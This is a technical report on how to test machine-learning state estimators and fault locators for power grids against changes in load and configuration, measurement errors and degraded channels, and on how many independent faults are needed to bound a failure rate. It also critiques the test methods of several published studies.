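Take a feeder on which a source at 1.0 p.u. supplies customer A through one line, and a second line runs on from A to customer B. A spare line, normally switched off, joins the source directly to B. Each line has a resistance $r$ of 0.02 p.u. If we ignore reactance and losses, the normal voltages are

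$$V_A = 1 - r(P_A + P_B), \qquad V_B = V_A - r P_B,$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the net powers that the customers draw.

| Condition | Voltage at A (p.u.) | Voltage at B (p.u.) |
|---|---|---|
| Both customers draw 1.0 p.u. | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Both draw 1.5 p.u. | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Both draw 1.0 p.u. and solar panels at B produce 2.0 p.u. | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Both draw 1.0 p.u., spare line on, line from source to A off | 0.94 | 0.96 |

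The first three rows follow the same formula. A model trained only on loads near 1.0 p.u. may still fail on the other two, especially with solar power, which makes the voltage rise along the feeder instead of falling. Training on more varied loads would fix this.

The last row has the same loads as the first, but the voltages are swapped. A model that receives only the loads can't be right in both cases, however much training data it has. It needs the switch positions, or a measurement that reveals them, such as the voltage at B.

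Changing the generators can affect a fault estimator in the same way as switching. A conventional generator feeds several times its normal current into a nearby short circuit, whereas the electronics of a solar or wind plant usually limit its current to slightly more than normal. Replacing the generator with such a plant weakens the source, so the same voltage dip corresponds to a different fault resistance.

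### Load levels and generation

In a simple load test, the tester trains the model on loads up to the usual peak and tests it at, say, 110%, 125% and 150% of that peak. Multiplying every load by the same factor keeps each customer's share of the total unchanged, so another test should change the shares, for example by doubling the load in one district. For generation, the tester should withhold whole combinations of running plants, because a random split of hours would leave nearly every combination in the training set.

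The tester then solves the power flow for each case and checks that voltages and line currents stay within the declared operating range. The test report should include the number of cases that fail this check, since a high number may mean the planned range is unrealistic.

*Hard-Constrained Probabilistic Factor Graph Neural Network for Distribution System State Estimation* includes a load test on a 14-bus grid. A neural network first estimates the state and an uncertainty, and three correction steps similar to those of WLS then adjust this estimate towards the measurements. These steps use the network equations and force the net power to zero at buses without customers. Meters cover half of the voltages and power injections, and pseudo-measurements fill in where needed.

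As loads rose to 150% of normal, this estimator's voltage errors stayed small. WLS had much larger errors throughout, but they also changed little. Only a plain graph neural network became clearly worse. Because WLS has no training range, its stability shows that the higher loads did not make the estimation problem itself much harder.

However, the pseudo-measurements may have made the test too easy. The paper simulates them by adding errors, typically of 10%, to the true values. If it did the same in this test, the pseudo-measurements rose with the load. A utility's pseudo-measurements come from historical data, so after an unnoticed 50% rise in load they would be a third too low.

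The same paper tests new generation on a 43-bus low-voltage feeder by adding solar panels at one to three buses that had no customers during training. The median voltage error stayed close to its original value, but with three new sites, the 99th percentile error on one phase rose from 0.32 to 0.84 volts. The paper does not say whether the correction steps still forced the power at those buses to zero.

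### Outages and switch patterns

Configurations change often enough in practice that an estimator will have to handle many of them. *Topology-Aware Graph Neural Network-based State Estimation for PMU-Unobservable Power Systems* (Moshtagh, Azimian and colleagues, 2025) reports how many lines and transformers were in service at a utility in the eastern United States. Over 360 snapshots in six months, the number changed by about two on average from one snapshot to the next.

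To withhold configurations, a tester can proceed as follows.

1. List the candidates. On a transmission grid, these are single line outages and then combinations of them. On a distribution feeder, which normally has no loops, close one open line and then open another line on the loop that this creates.
2. Check that every bus still has a path to a source.
3. Solve the power flow, and set aside cases that have no solution or fall outside the declared operating range.
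4. Compare the lines in service with those in every training configuration, and remove duplicates.
5. Calculate the voltages in the new configuration and in the most similar training configuration under the same loads, and record the largest difference.
6. Withhold each chosen configuration with all its load cases.

The fifth step shows whether the test is strict enough. On the two-customer feeder, switching changes each voltage by 0.02 p.u. If the tolerance were 0.03 p.u., an estimator that ignored the switching would pass.

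Combinations of outages also differ in how new they are. If the training data include separate outages of lines 1 and 2, losing both at once is a new combination of familiar outages. Losing two lines that were always in service during training is a harder test, and the two kinds need separate scores.

The check for duplicates matters because randomly drawn configurations can repeat. In *IP-GNO*, Kumar, Jhari and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the standard 33-bus feeder in 120 randomly drawn configurations, each with one line closed and another opened. Eight load cases for each gave 960 samples, which they divided 70/15/15. But the standard feeder allows only 59 such exchanges. Even if the split kept the eight load cases of each draw together, about three-quarters of the test draws would repeat a training configuration by chance.

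Yaniv, Golinski and Goebel (2026), in *Robust and Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Power Systems State Estimation*, tested several models on five grids from SimBench, a public collection of German-style distribution networks. In each grid, they randomly selected up to 20% of the buses and looked there for redundant lines, which can be switched off without disconnecting any bus. They switched each redundant line one to ten times over a simulated year. They added redundant lines to the low-voltage grids, which had none.

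This procedure ensures that the configurations are feasible, but not that the test configurations are new. Yaniv and colleagues divided the data 80/10/10 and do not mention withholding any configuration. If a grid has five redundant lines that each switch five or six times a year, there are about 28 periods between switching events, each with about 1,250 quarter-hourly samples. Under a random split, a typical test sample would share its configuration with about 1,000 training samples.

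The table gives the root-mean-square voltage errors for two models, in thousandths of a p.u. The graph model weights each neighbouring bus using data about the connecting line, including its switch position. The MLP has no built-in information about how the buses are connected.

| Buses in grid | Graph model, 20% measured | MLP, 20% measured | Graph model, 90% measured | MLP, 90% measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
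| 15 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 59 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 99 | 1.56 | 1.63 | 0.24 | 1.56 |
| 144 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| 248 | 5.69 | 3.41 | 1.96 | 2.61 |

The graph model beats the MLP on every grid when 90% of the measurements are available, but has no clear advantage at 20%. On the three largest grids, it beats the MLP consistently only once availability reaches 60%, 70% and 80%, with the 80% threshold applying to the largest grid.

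The MLP's good results with few measurements are a reason to doubt that the configurations were new or made much difference, because an ordinary neural network should do poorly when switching changes the answers in ways absent from its training data. Separate scores for familiar and new configurations would settle the question. Yaniv and colleagues note that few studies withhold configurations, and cite earlier work in which graph neural networks generalised poorly to unseen ones.

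### Known and unknown changes

Every configuration test should state whether the estimator knew about the change. There are three cases to test.

| Actual grid | Configuration given to the estimator | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Switched | Updated | Adaptation to a known change |
| Switched | Old | The effect of an undetected change |
| Unchanged | Wrongly updated | The effect of a false switch signal |

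Good results in the first case say nothing about the other two. MISO's failure in 2003 was an undetected change.

Even an estimator that normally has the current configuration will sometimes use an old one. If switch positions arrive through SCADA every 2 to 10 seconds, an estimator that runs 30 times a second will produce between 60 and 300 estimates using the old configuration after a line trips. Many short circuits end with a line tripping, so a claim that covers the seconds after a fault needs both tests.

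The factor-graph estimator's switching test belongs to the first case. The model was trained only on the original layout of the 14-bus grid, then was tested on layouts with one or more switch changes, using up to four layouts for each number of changes. It received the correct new layout each time. Its voltage error grew with the number of changes, but less than that of a plain graph neural network. The paper does not compare either model with WLS in this test, although WLS can also use a new layout without retraining.

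Much of this ability to adapt may come from the correction steps, which use the updated network equations. On the 43-bus feeder in its normal configuration, adding these steps to the neural network cut the voltage error by 56%. Repeating that comparison after switching would show how much the neural network itself contributes. After an undetected change, the same steps could make the estimate worse, because they would pull it towards the equations of the wrong network.

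The closest evidence on that risk is a test with errors in the network model. Most homes connect to only one of the three phases, and utilities don't always know which. When the 43-bus model had the wrong phase for five of its seven customers, the median voltage error rose to as much as 4.6 times its original value. Errors of up to 20% in the line impedances had almost no effect. The list of lines in service was correct throughout, so neither result covers undetected switching. Together, they show that an error in the network's connections can matter far more than an error in a line's properties.

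Moshtagh and colleagues' test is harder to classify. They trained a graph neural network on a single configuration of a 118-bus grid to estimate the voltage at every bus from PMUs at the eleven 345-kilovolt buses. To test it, they took the lines whose loss would not split the grid and opened the five with the highest power flow, one at a time. They also tested simultaneous outages of two and three lines. The graph network's errors stayed low, while those of an ordinary neural network rose sharply.

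The paper does not state whether the graph network received the new list of connections during these tests. Its mathematical analysis assumes an updated list, but its introduction argues for a method that handles line openings without a separate program to detect them. If the model had the old list, the results would be much stronger, because they would apply to undetected changes.

The choice of outages also limits the result. Moshtagh and colleagues suggest that outages of heavily loaded lines may be the worst single outages, but also note that performance depends on how close the outage is to a PMU. The three branches in their multiple-outage test each have one end at a 345-kilovolt bus, so each is right next to a PMU. An outage of a lower-voltage line far from any PMU could be harder for the model, even if the line carries less power.

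### The upper bound under a configuration change

Moshtagh and colleagues also derive what their abstract calls an upper bound on the estimation error after a change of configuration. Let $A$ be the matrix that records which buses are connected, $X$ the measurements at the buses and $\Phi$ the trained network's output. A prime marks the values after the change. If the change in $A$ has a norm of at most $\varepsilon$, the bound is

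$$\|\Phi(A,X) - \Phi(A',X')\| \le \sqrt{2}\,\lambda\,\delta\,\varepsilon\,L\,B^{L-1}F^{L-2}.$$

Here $\lambda$ measures the size of the inputs, $\delta$ is the largest trained weight, $B$ limits the norm of any weight times $A'$, $L$ is the number of layers and $F$ is the number of features in each layer.

The left-hand side is the change in the model's output, not its error. On the two-customer feeder, switching raises the voltage at B from 0.94 to 0.96 p.u. A model that keeps returning 0.94 satisfies any such bound, because its output has not changed, yet it is now wrong by 0.02 p.u. To limit the error itself, we need two more terms:

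$$\|\Phi' - V'\| \le \|\Phi - V\| + \|\Phi' - \Phi\| + \|V' - V\|,$$

where $V$ and $V'$ are the true states before and after the change. The paper bounds only the middle term on the right. A good estimator has to change its output when the true state changes, so a very small middle term can even be a bad sign.

The proof also treats the change in the buses' features as negligible, because it assumes that a configuration change has only local effects. This is a strong assumption for outages of heavily loaded lines, which can shift power flows across the grid. It also makes the bound wrong when the configuration given to the model omits the outage. Then $A' = A$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, so the bound implies that the output cannot change, but the outage changes the PMU readings and therefore the output.

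The proof also assumes that every layer combines neighbouring buses with fixed weights, but the tested model has a layer whose weights depend on the measurements. In addition, the proof drops a factor of $F$ when it sums over the features of the last hidden layer, so the exponent of $F$ should be $L-1$. Correcting this makes the bound 50 times larger for the tested model, which has 50 features. Moshtagh and colleagues do not report $\delta$ or $B$, so a tester can't calculate the bound and compare it with a tolerance. The outage simulations are much better evidence about this model than the bound.

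### Whole grids

A tester who withholds whole grids should check where each network came from, because many public test grids are modified versions of others. The largest grid in Kumar and colleagues' study has 2,522 buses and is a piece of the IEEE 8500-node feeder, so a model trained on that feeder would need a different test. When only a few grids are available, the tester can train on all but one, test on the remaining one, and repeat for each grid.

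Kumar and colleagues trained their model on the 33-bus feeder alone and tested it on four other feeders without retraining. The model is a neural operator, a network designed to learn to solve a family of equations rather than fit one grid. It imitates an old iterative method that repeatedly updates each bus's voltage using the voltages of neighbouring buses. The model applies the same learned step at every bus, using the admittances of the connecting lines, so it can run on a grid of any size.

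With eight layers, information can travel only eight lines in this way, too few to cross the training feeder. The model therefore relies on inputs calculated beforehand for the whole feeder, such as a rough estimate of the voltage angles. Removing that estimate nearly quadrupled the voltage error on the training feeder.

The table compares the model's average voltage error on each feeder after training on that feeder and after training only on the 33-bus one.

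| Test feeder | Trained on same feeder (p.u.) | Trained on 33-bus feeder (p.u.) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69-bus | 0.0027 | 0.0232 | 8.7 |
| 123-bus | 0.0019 | 0.0216 | 11.5 |
| 136-bus | 0.0009 | 0.0382 | 41.1 |
| 2,522-bus | 0.0008 | 0.0307 | 36.5 |

This was the best of five neural networks on all four unseen feeders. Some of the others failed completely, including one whose average error of 13.7 p.u. on the largest feeder implies physically impossible voltages. But even the best model's average error is above 0.02 p.u. on every unseen feeder, so it could not support a claim that all its voltage estimates are within 0.02 p.u. of the truth.

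The model's average error of 0.0232 p.u. may also be little better than that from guessing the same voltage at every bus. On the standard 69-bus feeder with its usual loads, guessing 1.0 p.u. everywhere gives an average error of about 0.027 p.u. The comparison is rough because the study's test cases vary the loads and switch positions.

The model also received far more information than a state estimator normally would, including the correct network, every line's admittance and the exact power at every bus. A conventional power-flow program can calculate the voltages from the same information, and Kumar and colleagues used one to produce the true values. Their cross-grid test therefore measures how well a fast approximate solver transfers to new feeders, not how well the model would perform on a new feeder with few meters or an outdated network model. They recommend treating its raw output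 on new feeders as a screening estimate or an initial guess.

Two choices make the reported errors somewhat optimistic. The averages cover five training runs but leave out any run flagged as an outlier, while a utility would have to use whichever model its training produced. Kumar and colleagues also used results on the 69-bus feeder to decide where to place one component of the model. The version tested across grids was not trained on that feeder, but the feeder influenced its design, so only the other three count as fully held out.

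## Testing noise, bias, timing errors and missing channels

An estimator can fail on a familiar fault in a familiar grid because an instrument has drifted, lost clock synchronization or stopped reporting. These measurement problems are easier to test than changes to the grid because the tester can add them to existing event data. The tester then scores the estimator twice on each fault, once with clean readings and once with degraded ones, so any difference between the scores comes from the measurement problem alone.

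### Seven errors and how to inject them

In the table, $z$ is the true reading, $z'$ is the degraded one, and $\xi$ is a random number from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Error | Usual cause | How to inject it | Where to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Electronics, interference | $z' = z + \sigma\xi$ | Total error of 1% for a PMU |
| Heavy-tailed error | Failing sensors, garbled messages | Noise as above, plus $k\sigma\xi$ in a share $\eta$ of the readings | The utility's own records of bad data |
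| Constant bias | Wrong ratio in an instrument transformer | $z' = (1+b)\,z$ | 1% for currents, 3% for voltages |
| Current-transformer saturation | Too much magnetic flux in the iron core | Flux model (below) | Depends on the transformer and the fault |
| Clock error $\delta$ | Lost satellite signal, wrong settings | $V' = V e^{j2\pi f\delta}$ for phasors, a time shift for waveforms | Up to 32 microseconds at 50 hertz |
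| Lost channel | Broken sensor, wire or link | Whatever value the real system would deliver | One channel, then one device, then one substation |
| Lower sampling rate | Old equipment, limited bandwidth | Filter, then keep every $k$-th sample | 1 to 10 kilohertz for relays |

The 1% limit for PMUs comes from IEC/IEEE 60255-118-1 and applies to steady conditions. The bias limits come from the IEC 61869 standards and apply to common protection-class transformers (classes 5P and 3P) under normal conditions. These limits are for equipment in good order, so a tester should also try errors several times larger.

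Researchers usually express noise as a signal-to-noise ratio of $S$ decibels, which corresponds to $\sigma = z_{\text{rms}} \times 10^{-S/20}$. Noise is 1% of the signal at 40 decibels, 10% at 20 decibels and 32% at 10 decibels. Much of the noise averages out when a PMU fits a phasor to many samples. With 128 samples per cycle and noise of 20 decibels, the typical phasor error is only about 1.3%. A bias doesn't average out, since a voltage transformer that reads 2% low gives a phasor that is 2% low however many samples the PMU uses. The tester should therefore draw a new $\xi$ for every sample but keep $b$ and $\delta$ constant throughout an event, because a bias redrawn for every window would act as noise.

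A current transformer reproduces the current correctly only while the flux in its core stays below a limit $\lambda_s$. In a simple model, the flux is

$$\lambda(t) = R_b \int_0^t i(s)\, ds,$$

where $i$ is the scaled-down current and $R_b$ is the resistance of the circuit connected to the transformer. Once the flux reaches $\lambda_s$, the output drops to almost zero until the current reverses. The recorded wave then has missing pieces, which lowers its magnitude and shifts its angle.

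When a channel is lost, the tester has to find out what the receiving software does. Some systems insert a zero, while others repeat the last value or mark the reading as missing. A zero voltage looks like a severe short circuit nearby, and a repeated value can hide a real short circuit.

The sampling rates in the table come from *Impact of Data Sparsity on Machine Learning for Fault Detection* by Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2025). They imitated slower equipment by discarding samples from a 20-kilohertz simulation, and they mention no filter. A real recorder first filters out fast components, which would otherwise show up as false slow ones. At 400 samples a second, for example, a 350-hertz component gives exactly the same samples as a 50-hertz one.

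### How much error a clock can cause

The 1% limit for PMUs applies to the total vector error, which combines errors in magnitude and angle:

$$\text{TVE} = \frac{|V' - V|}{|V|} .$$

At grid frequency $f$ in hertz, a clock error of $\delta$ seconds rotates the phasor by $\theta = 360° \times f\delta$, or 0.018° per microsecond at 50 hertz. If the magnitude is exact, the total vector error is $2\sin(\theta/2)$, which for small angles is nearly $\theta$ in radians. A rotation of 0.01 radians, or 0.57°, therefore reaches a 1% error limit. This takes a clock error of about 32 microseconds at 50 hertz, or 27 microseconds at 60 hertz.

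Magnitude and angle errors combine roughly like the two shorter sides of a right triangle, with the total error as the longest side. If the magnitude is off by 0.8%, the angle can contribute only 0.6% before the total exceeds 1%. At 50 hertz, that 0.6% corresponds to a timing error of about 19 microseconds.

### Robustness or remaining information

Suppose an estimator has learned to average the readings of two equally accurate voltmeters on the same bus. The true voltage is 1.00 p.u., but the second meter fails and reads zero, so the estimator returns 0.50 p.u. If the tester retrains the estimator on data in which the second meter always reads zero, it learns to use only the first meter, and its estimate is again close to 1.00 p.u.

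Training an estimator on clean data and testing it on degraded data measures robustness, which is what matters at the moment an instrument fails. Retraining it on degraded data measures how much information remains in the other readings. A good result after retraining shows that the utility could prepare a backup model for that failure, but not that the installed model would stay accurate. The biased-reading test by Falas and colleagues and the unseen-PMU test by Karabulut and colleagues both measured robustness.

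A designer can also train a single model with randomly chosen channels missing. The test should then include combinations of missing channels that never occurred in training.

### Lost channels, slower sampling and gaps

In December 2025, Oelhaf and colleagues published a study of degraded measurements on the PROTECT-90 network. Their neural networks had two hidden layers and took 50-millisecond windows of measurements from all eight relay locations as input. Location errors are averages, expressed as percentages of line length.

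| Degradation | Fault type (F1) | Location error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 7.8 |
| All voltages lost | 0.99 | 13.4 |
| All currents lost | 0.99 | 20.6 |
| One phase lost | 0.85–0.87 | about 9.8 |
| All relays at bus 1 lost | 0.99 | 10.7 |
| All relays at bus 2 lost | 0.99 | 15.9 |
| All relays at bus 3 lost | 0.99 | 9.2 |
| Sampling at 400 Hz instead of 6,400 Hz | 0.985 | 8.2 |
| Sampling at 100 Hz | 0.894 | 14.7 |
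| Gap of 5 to 20 ms in all channels | 0.986–0.990 | 7.5–7.7 |
| Gap of 40 ms in all channels | not reported | 8.1 |

The number of lost channels poorly predicts how much the fault-type score drops. Losing all voltages removes half of the 48 channels but leaves the score unchanged, while losing one phase removes only a third and causes the largest drop. Either the three currents or the three voltages are enough to show which phases a fault involves. Without phase A, a fault from phases A and B to ground can look much like one from phase B to ground.

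Locating the fault depends much more on having both kinds of measurement. Without currents, the location error is 20.6%, not far below the 25% from always guessing the midpoint of the line. Bus 2 is the most important substation because it lies between the two pairs of lines and has four of the eight relays.

Oelhaf and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the networks for each degradation. They write that they trained a baseline model on complete data and measured changes relative to it, which they could have done with or without retraining. Some of the results offer clues about which they did.

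- **Lower sampling rate.** The network has 15,360 inputs, one for each of 320 samples in 48 channels. At half the sampling rate, a window supplies only 7,680 values. Oelhaf and colleagues must therefore have either trained new networks or stretched the windows back to their original length.
- **Lost voltages or currents.** The fault-type score changed by at most 0.06% when half of the inputs became zero. This would be surprising for a network that had always received both.
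- **Gaps.** A gap of 40 milliseconds sets four-fifths of each window to zero, but the location error rose by only 3.5%. Retraining again seems the likelier explanation.
- **Lost phases, relays and substations.** These results fit either protocol.

The table is most safely read as showing how much information remains without voltage measurements. A utility should not conclude from it that an installed fault classifier would keep working after losing all of them.

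The 100-hertz result also depends on how the samples were removed. Two samples per cycle can fall near the peaks of a 50-hertz wave or near its zero crossings, so the same fault may look large or almost invisible. A real recorder sampling at that rate would need a filter that removed most of the 50-hertz wave. So the result is not a good prediction of how a slow recorder would perform.

### A puzzling result about voltages

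The earlier study by Oelhaf and colleagues, on data sparsity, reached different results. They simulated 4,000 three-phase faults on a grid with the same layout and trained a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on the answer. Its tasks included detecting a fault and identifying which of the four lines had it. They do not mention retraining here either.

| Lost measurements | Detecting a fault (F1) | Identifying the line (F1) |
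|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| All voltages | 1.000 | 0.443 |
| All currents | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| All relays at bus 2 | 0.999 | 0.900 |

Losing voltages appears to ruin line identification, while losing currents appears to make no difference. This result is hard to reconcile with the circuit. Each pair of parallel lines joins the same two buses, and relays at the same bus measure the same voltage, so a model with only voltages could tell which pair has the fault but would have to guess between its two lines, scoring around 0.5. A model retrained on currents alone should identify the line easily, because fault current flows into the faulted line from both ends.

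If the labels for lost voltages and lost currents were swapped, both scores would make sense, but this is only a guess. A utility should repeat the test before using it to decide which instruments need a backup.

### Noise, clipping and timing errors

In the August 2026 case study, Oelhaf and colleagues trained each model once on clean data and then degraded the test data. They kept the scaling factors from the clean data, as an installed system would. For each level of error, they averaged results over five random draws in each of the five cross-validation folds.

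The tests added noise to every channel, shifted the samples from each relay by a separate random offset, and cut off the peaks of the current waves to roughly imitate saturation. The timing levels of 2 and 4 samples correspond to 312.5 and 625 microseconds. All results use 20-millisecond windows.

| Error | MLP, location error (%) | Boosted trees, location error (%) | MLP, fault type (macro-F1) | Boosted trees, fault type (macro-F1) |
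|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.20 | 14.78 | 0.991 | 0.745 |
| Noise, 20 dB | 10.48 | 14.91 | 0.989 | 0.592 |
| Noise, 10 dB | 12.55 | 15.75 | 0.982 | 0.274 |
| Currents clipped at 50% of peak | 15.91 | 17.44 | 0.982 | 0.682 |
| Currents clipped at 30% of peak | 24.36 | 20.56 | 0.959 | 0.534 |
| Timing, 2 samples | 12.30 | 15.05 | not reported | not reported |
| Timing, 4 samples | 15.06 | 15.28 | 0.983 | 0.682 |

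The MLP had a lower location error than the boosted trees on clean data but was less robust. The most severe clipping multiplied the MLP's error by 2.4, leaving it little better than guessing the midpoint, and multiplied the boosted trees' error by 1.4. The MLP was more robust at identifying fault type. Its score stayed above 0.95 throughout, while noise reduced the boosted trees' score from 0.745 to 0.274.

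Although the MLP was fragile, it still located faults more accurately than the boosted trees in every test except the one with the most severe clipping. With timing errors of 4 samples, the standard deviation of the MLP's results across folds rose from 0.25 to 2.94 percentage points, and its lead over the boosted trees was tiny compared with that variation.

These results show that a tester cannot infer robustness from clean scores. However, Oelhaf and colleagues degraded the inputs of only two models, which is too few to establish that accurate models tend to be fragile. They did not run this test on the convolutional network or the two-ended locator, both of which had lower clean location errors than the MLP. The boosted trees' weakness on fault type may also depend on their settings, as their clean score did.

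The error levels were severe. Even the smaller timing error is about ten times the 32 microseconds that would use up a PMU's error allowance. Clipping a sine wave at 50% of its peak lowers its 50-hertz component by 39%, and clipping at 30% lowers it by 62%. Because each current is clipped relative to its own peak, the method distorts even ordinary load currents that would never saturate a real transformer. Oelhaf and colleagues describe the clipping as a deliberately simple substitute and leave a flux-based model to later work.

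### Outliers

An outlier is a reading with an error far larger than normal noise. WLS is sensitive to outliers because it squares the residuals. Weighted least absolute value (WLAV) estimation minimises their absolute values instead. If three equally accurate voltmeters on one bus read 1.00, 1.01 and 0.70 p.u., WLS returns their average, 0.90, and WLAV returns the middle value, 1.00.

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Power System Robust State Estimation As a Layer*, built a version of WLAV into a neural network. One layer solves the estimation problem using simplified grid equations, and training adjusts each measurement's weight. Further layers turn the solution into voltages and angles.

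The simulated measurements have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 p.u. By default, 15% of the readings also receive extra noise that is 30 times larger. The training and test data contain the same kind of outliers, so the standard test measures performance on errors like those in the training data.

The learned weights are fixed after training, so they cannot adjust to whichever meter is currently wrong. But if the simulation always corrupts the same meters, the network can learn to give those meters less weight. A tester should therefore put the outliers on different meters in the test data than in the training data.

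Ding and colleagues also compared plain WLAV with WLS on a 9-bus grid, using 200 cases for each of five settings. One setting had no outliers, and the other four had outliers in 15% or 30% of the readings, with extra noise 10 or 50 times the normal level. The table gives the range of median errors across the five settings.

| Estimator | Voltage magnitude (p.u.) | Voltage angle |
|---|---|---|
| WLS | 0.0254–0.0258 | 0.0794–0.0796 |
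| WLAV | 0.022–0.023 | 0.063–0.064 |

Ding and colleagues take these results to confirm that WLAV is more robust. But the ranges include the setting without outliers, so even the worst outliers raised the median voltage error of WLS by at most 0.0004 p.u. WLAV was already more accurate without outliers, when the noise was purely Gaussian and WLS should have been at least as accurate.

Both errors are also more than 20 times the normal noise. The default measurements include the voltage at every bus, so without outliers, reading the voltmeters would have given an error of about 0.001 p.u. Something other than measurement error must dominate the comparison. One possible cause is the simplified form of the problem, which includes a term that favours states with low power losses, but it is unclear whether both estimators used this form.

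Outliers did widen the spread of errors, which a median doesn't show. A more informative test would first check that both estimators work properly on clean data, then compare their 95th-percentile errors as the share of outliers rises.

### Combining measurement errors with faults

Some measurement errors occur mainly during faults. The decaying offset in a fault current builds up flux in the core of a current transformer, and the peak flux can reach $1 + \omega\tau$ times what the same current would cause without the offset. In the earlier example of a 20-ohm circuit at 50 hertz, the decay time $\tau$ was 30 milliseconds for a 0.1-ohm fault and 5 milliseconds for a 10-ohm fault, so the factor is up to 10.4 for the first and 2.6 for the second. The 0.1-ohm fault also has a larger current. The peak flux depends on the onset angle too, because the angle affects the size of the offset.

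A tester who adds current-transformer saturation to randomly chosen events will put it in mild faults that would never cause it. Passing every simulated current through the same current-transformer model is better, because saturation then appears only where the fault would produce it.

A clock error can occur at any time, but its effect also depends on the fault. Consider the conventional two-ended locator, and suppose that the clock at one end is wrong, which turns both phasors from that end by a small angle $\theta$. If the line has a reactance of $x$ ohms per kilometre and negligible resistance, the locator's formula gives a distance error of about

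$$|\Delta d| \approx \frac{\theta R}{x},$$

where $R$ is the fault resistance and $\theta$ is in radians. The next table uses a typical reactance of 0.4 ohms per kilometre at 50 hertz.

| Clock error | 0.1-ohm fault | 10-ohm fault | 300-ohm fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 microseconds | 1 m | 80 m | 2.4 km |
| 32 microseconds | 3 m | 250 m | 7.5 km |
| 625 microseconds | 50 m | 4.9 km | Beyond the end of the line |

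The claim about the repair crew allowed a clock error of 10 microseconds and a distance error of 2 kilometres. Within the claim's fault resistance range of 0.1 to 10 ohms, the clock error barely affects the distance error. For a 300-ohm fault through a tree, the same clock error alone pushes the distance error past 2 kilometres. Separate tests of clock errors on ordinary faults and of high-resistance faults with perfect clocks would miss this problem.

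Fault type can matter just as much. In the data-sparsity study, Oelhaf and colleagues found that losing one phase's measurements made almost no difference to detecting a fault or identifying its line. They suggest this is because a three-phase fault affects all phases alike. In the December study, which had ten fault types, losing a phase harmed fault classification more than any other loss did. The tasks differ, but a utility that tested only three-phase faults could wrongly conclude that it doesn't need measurements from every phase.

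Testing such combinations requires little extra simulation. The fault-locator plan described earlier had six test sets. Running each set with clean data, and then with each of seven kinds of error at two levels, gives 90 scores from the same trained model. For each kind of error, one level should be at the limit of the declared operating range and the other well beyond it.

### Errors that agree with the network equations

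Conventional estimators can detect random errors because these errors rarely fit the network equations. In a linear model with $m$ equally accurate measurements and $n$ unknowns, on average $(m-n)/m$ of the squared random error appears in the residual, or half if there are twice as many measurements as unknowns.

Random noise practically never produces an error that leaves no trace in the residual, so even a million random tests would probably not include one. An attacker who can alter several readings can choose such an error. Tests with random errors are therefore weak evidence of how an estimator handles attacks, even if the random errors are much larger than the attacker's.

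Equipment faults can have a similar effect. If two voltmeters share a voltage transformer that reads 2% low, their readings agree but are both wrong. A simulation that gives each meter its own independent error doesn't reproduce this shared error, so the tester should apply one bias to all meters that share a transformer and one clock error to all channels that share a clock.

For deliberate errors, the declared operating range should include limits on how many readings an attacker could change and by how much. The tester can then search the simulation for the most harmful changes within those limits and report the resulting estimation error separately from the results for random noise. Without this test, the claim should exclude deliberate errors.

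## Counting how many independent faults a claim needs

An estimator that handles every test fault correctly may still fail on others. How high its failure rate could plausibly be depends on the number of independent faults tested, which is usually far smaller than the number of windows a study reports. A failure is any fault on which the estimator does not perform as claimed, for example by placing the fault more than 2 kilometres from its true position.

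### From test results to a failure rate

Suppose the estimator fails on a share $p$ of the faults that the claim covers, and the tester draws $n$ of those faults at random. The chance that the estimator passes every test is $(1-p)^n$. Testers usually rule out any $p$ that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The largest value left solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so with 95% confidence

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n},$$

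which is roughly $3/n$ once $n$ exceeds about 30. "95% confidence" means that an estimator with a failure rate above the bound would pass all $n$ tests less than 5% of the time. It does not mean a 95% probability that $p$ is below the bound, because that probability also depends on what we believed before the test.

If the estimator fails on $k$ of the $n$ faults, the bound is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

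$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05 .$$

| Independent test faults | Bound with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63.2% | 86.5% | 98.3% |
| 25 | 11.3% | 17.6% | 23.1% |
| 75 | 3.9% | 6.2% | 8.2% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

The row for three corresponds to the 14-bus test by Falas and colleagues, which withheld three fault locations. Even if their network had met a tolerance on all three, its failure rate at other locations could have been as high as 63%. The next two rows use the numbers of fault locations and separate faults behind the 76,875 windows of Karabulut and colleagues. The bounds in those rows would apply only if every fault were used for testing.

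The repair-crew claim allows a failure rate of 5% on each of four lines. Passing 59 faults on a line without a failure supports the claim for that line, so the whole test needs 236 faults. But this plan would reject most good estimators. An estimator that fails on only 1% of faults has a 9% chance of passing all 236. Allowing up to four failures in 181 faults per line keeps the same standard of proof and gives that estimator an 86% chance of passing, but it requires 724 faults in total.

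The tester has to choose the number of faults and the number of allowed failures before testing. Suppose the plan is to test 59 faults and allow no failures, but after one failure the tester adds 34 more faults, because one failure in 93 also gives an upper bound of 5% on the failure rate. An estimator with a true failure rate of 5% then passes 7.5% of the time instead of 4.8%.

### Why windows from one event do not count separately

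If a fault has an unusual resistance that confuses the model, the model will probably fail on most windows of that event. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between failures in two windows of the same event. It is 0 if windows fail independently and 1 if all the windows of an event succeed or fail together. With $m$ windows per event, each with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the event's average is

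$$\frac{1}{m^2}\left[m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1 + (m-1)\rho\right].$$

The bracketed factor on the right is called the design effect. Dividing the number of windows by it gives the number of independent windows that would be equally informative. The table applies this to 3,075 windows from one instrument, 41 for each of 75 faults, and assumes no failures.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Design effect | Equivalent independent windows | Bound on failure rate |
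|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,075 | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 615 | 0.49% |
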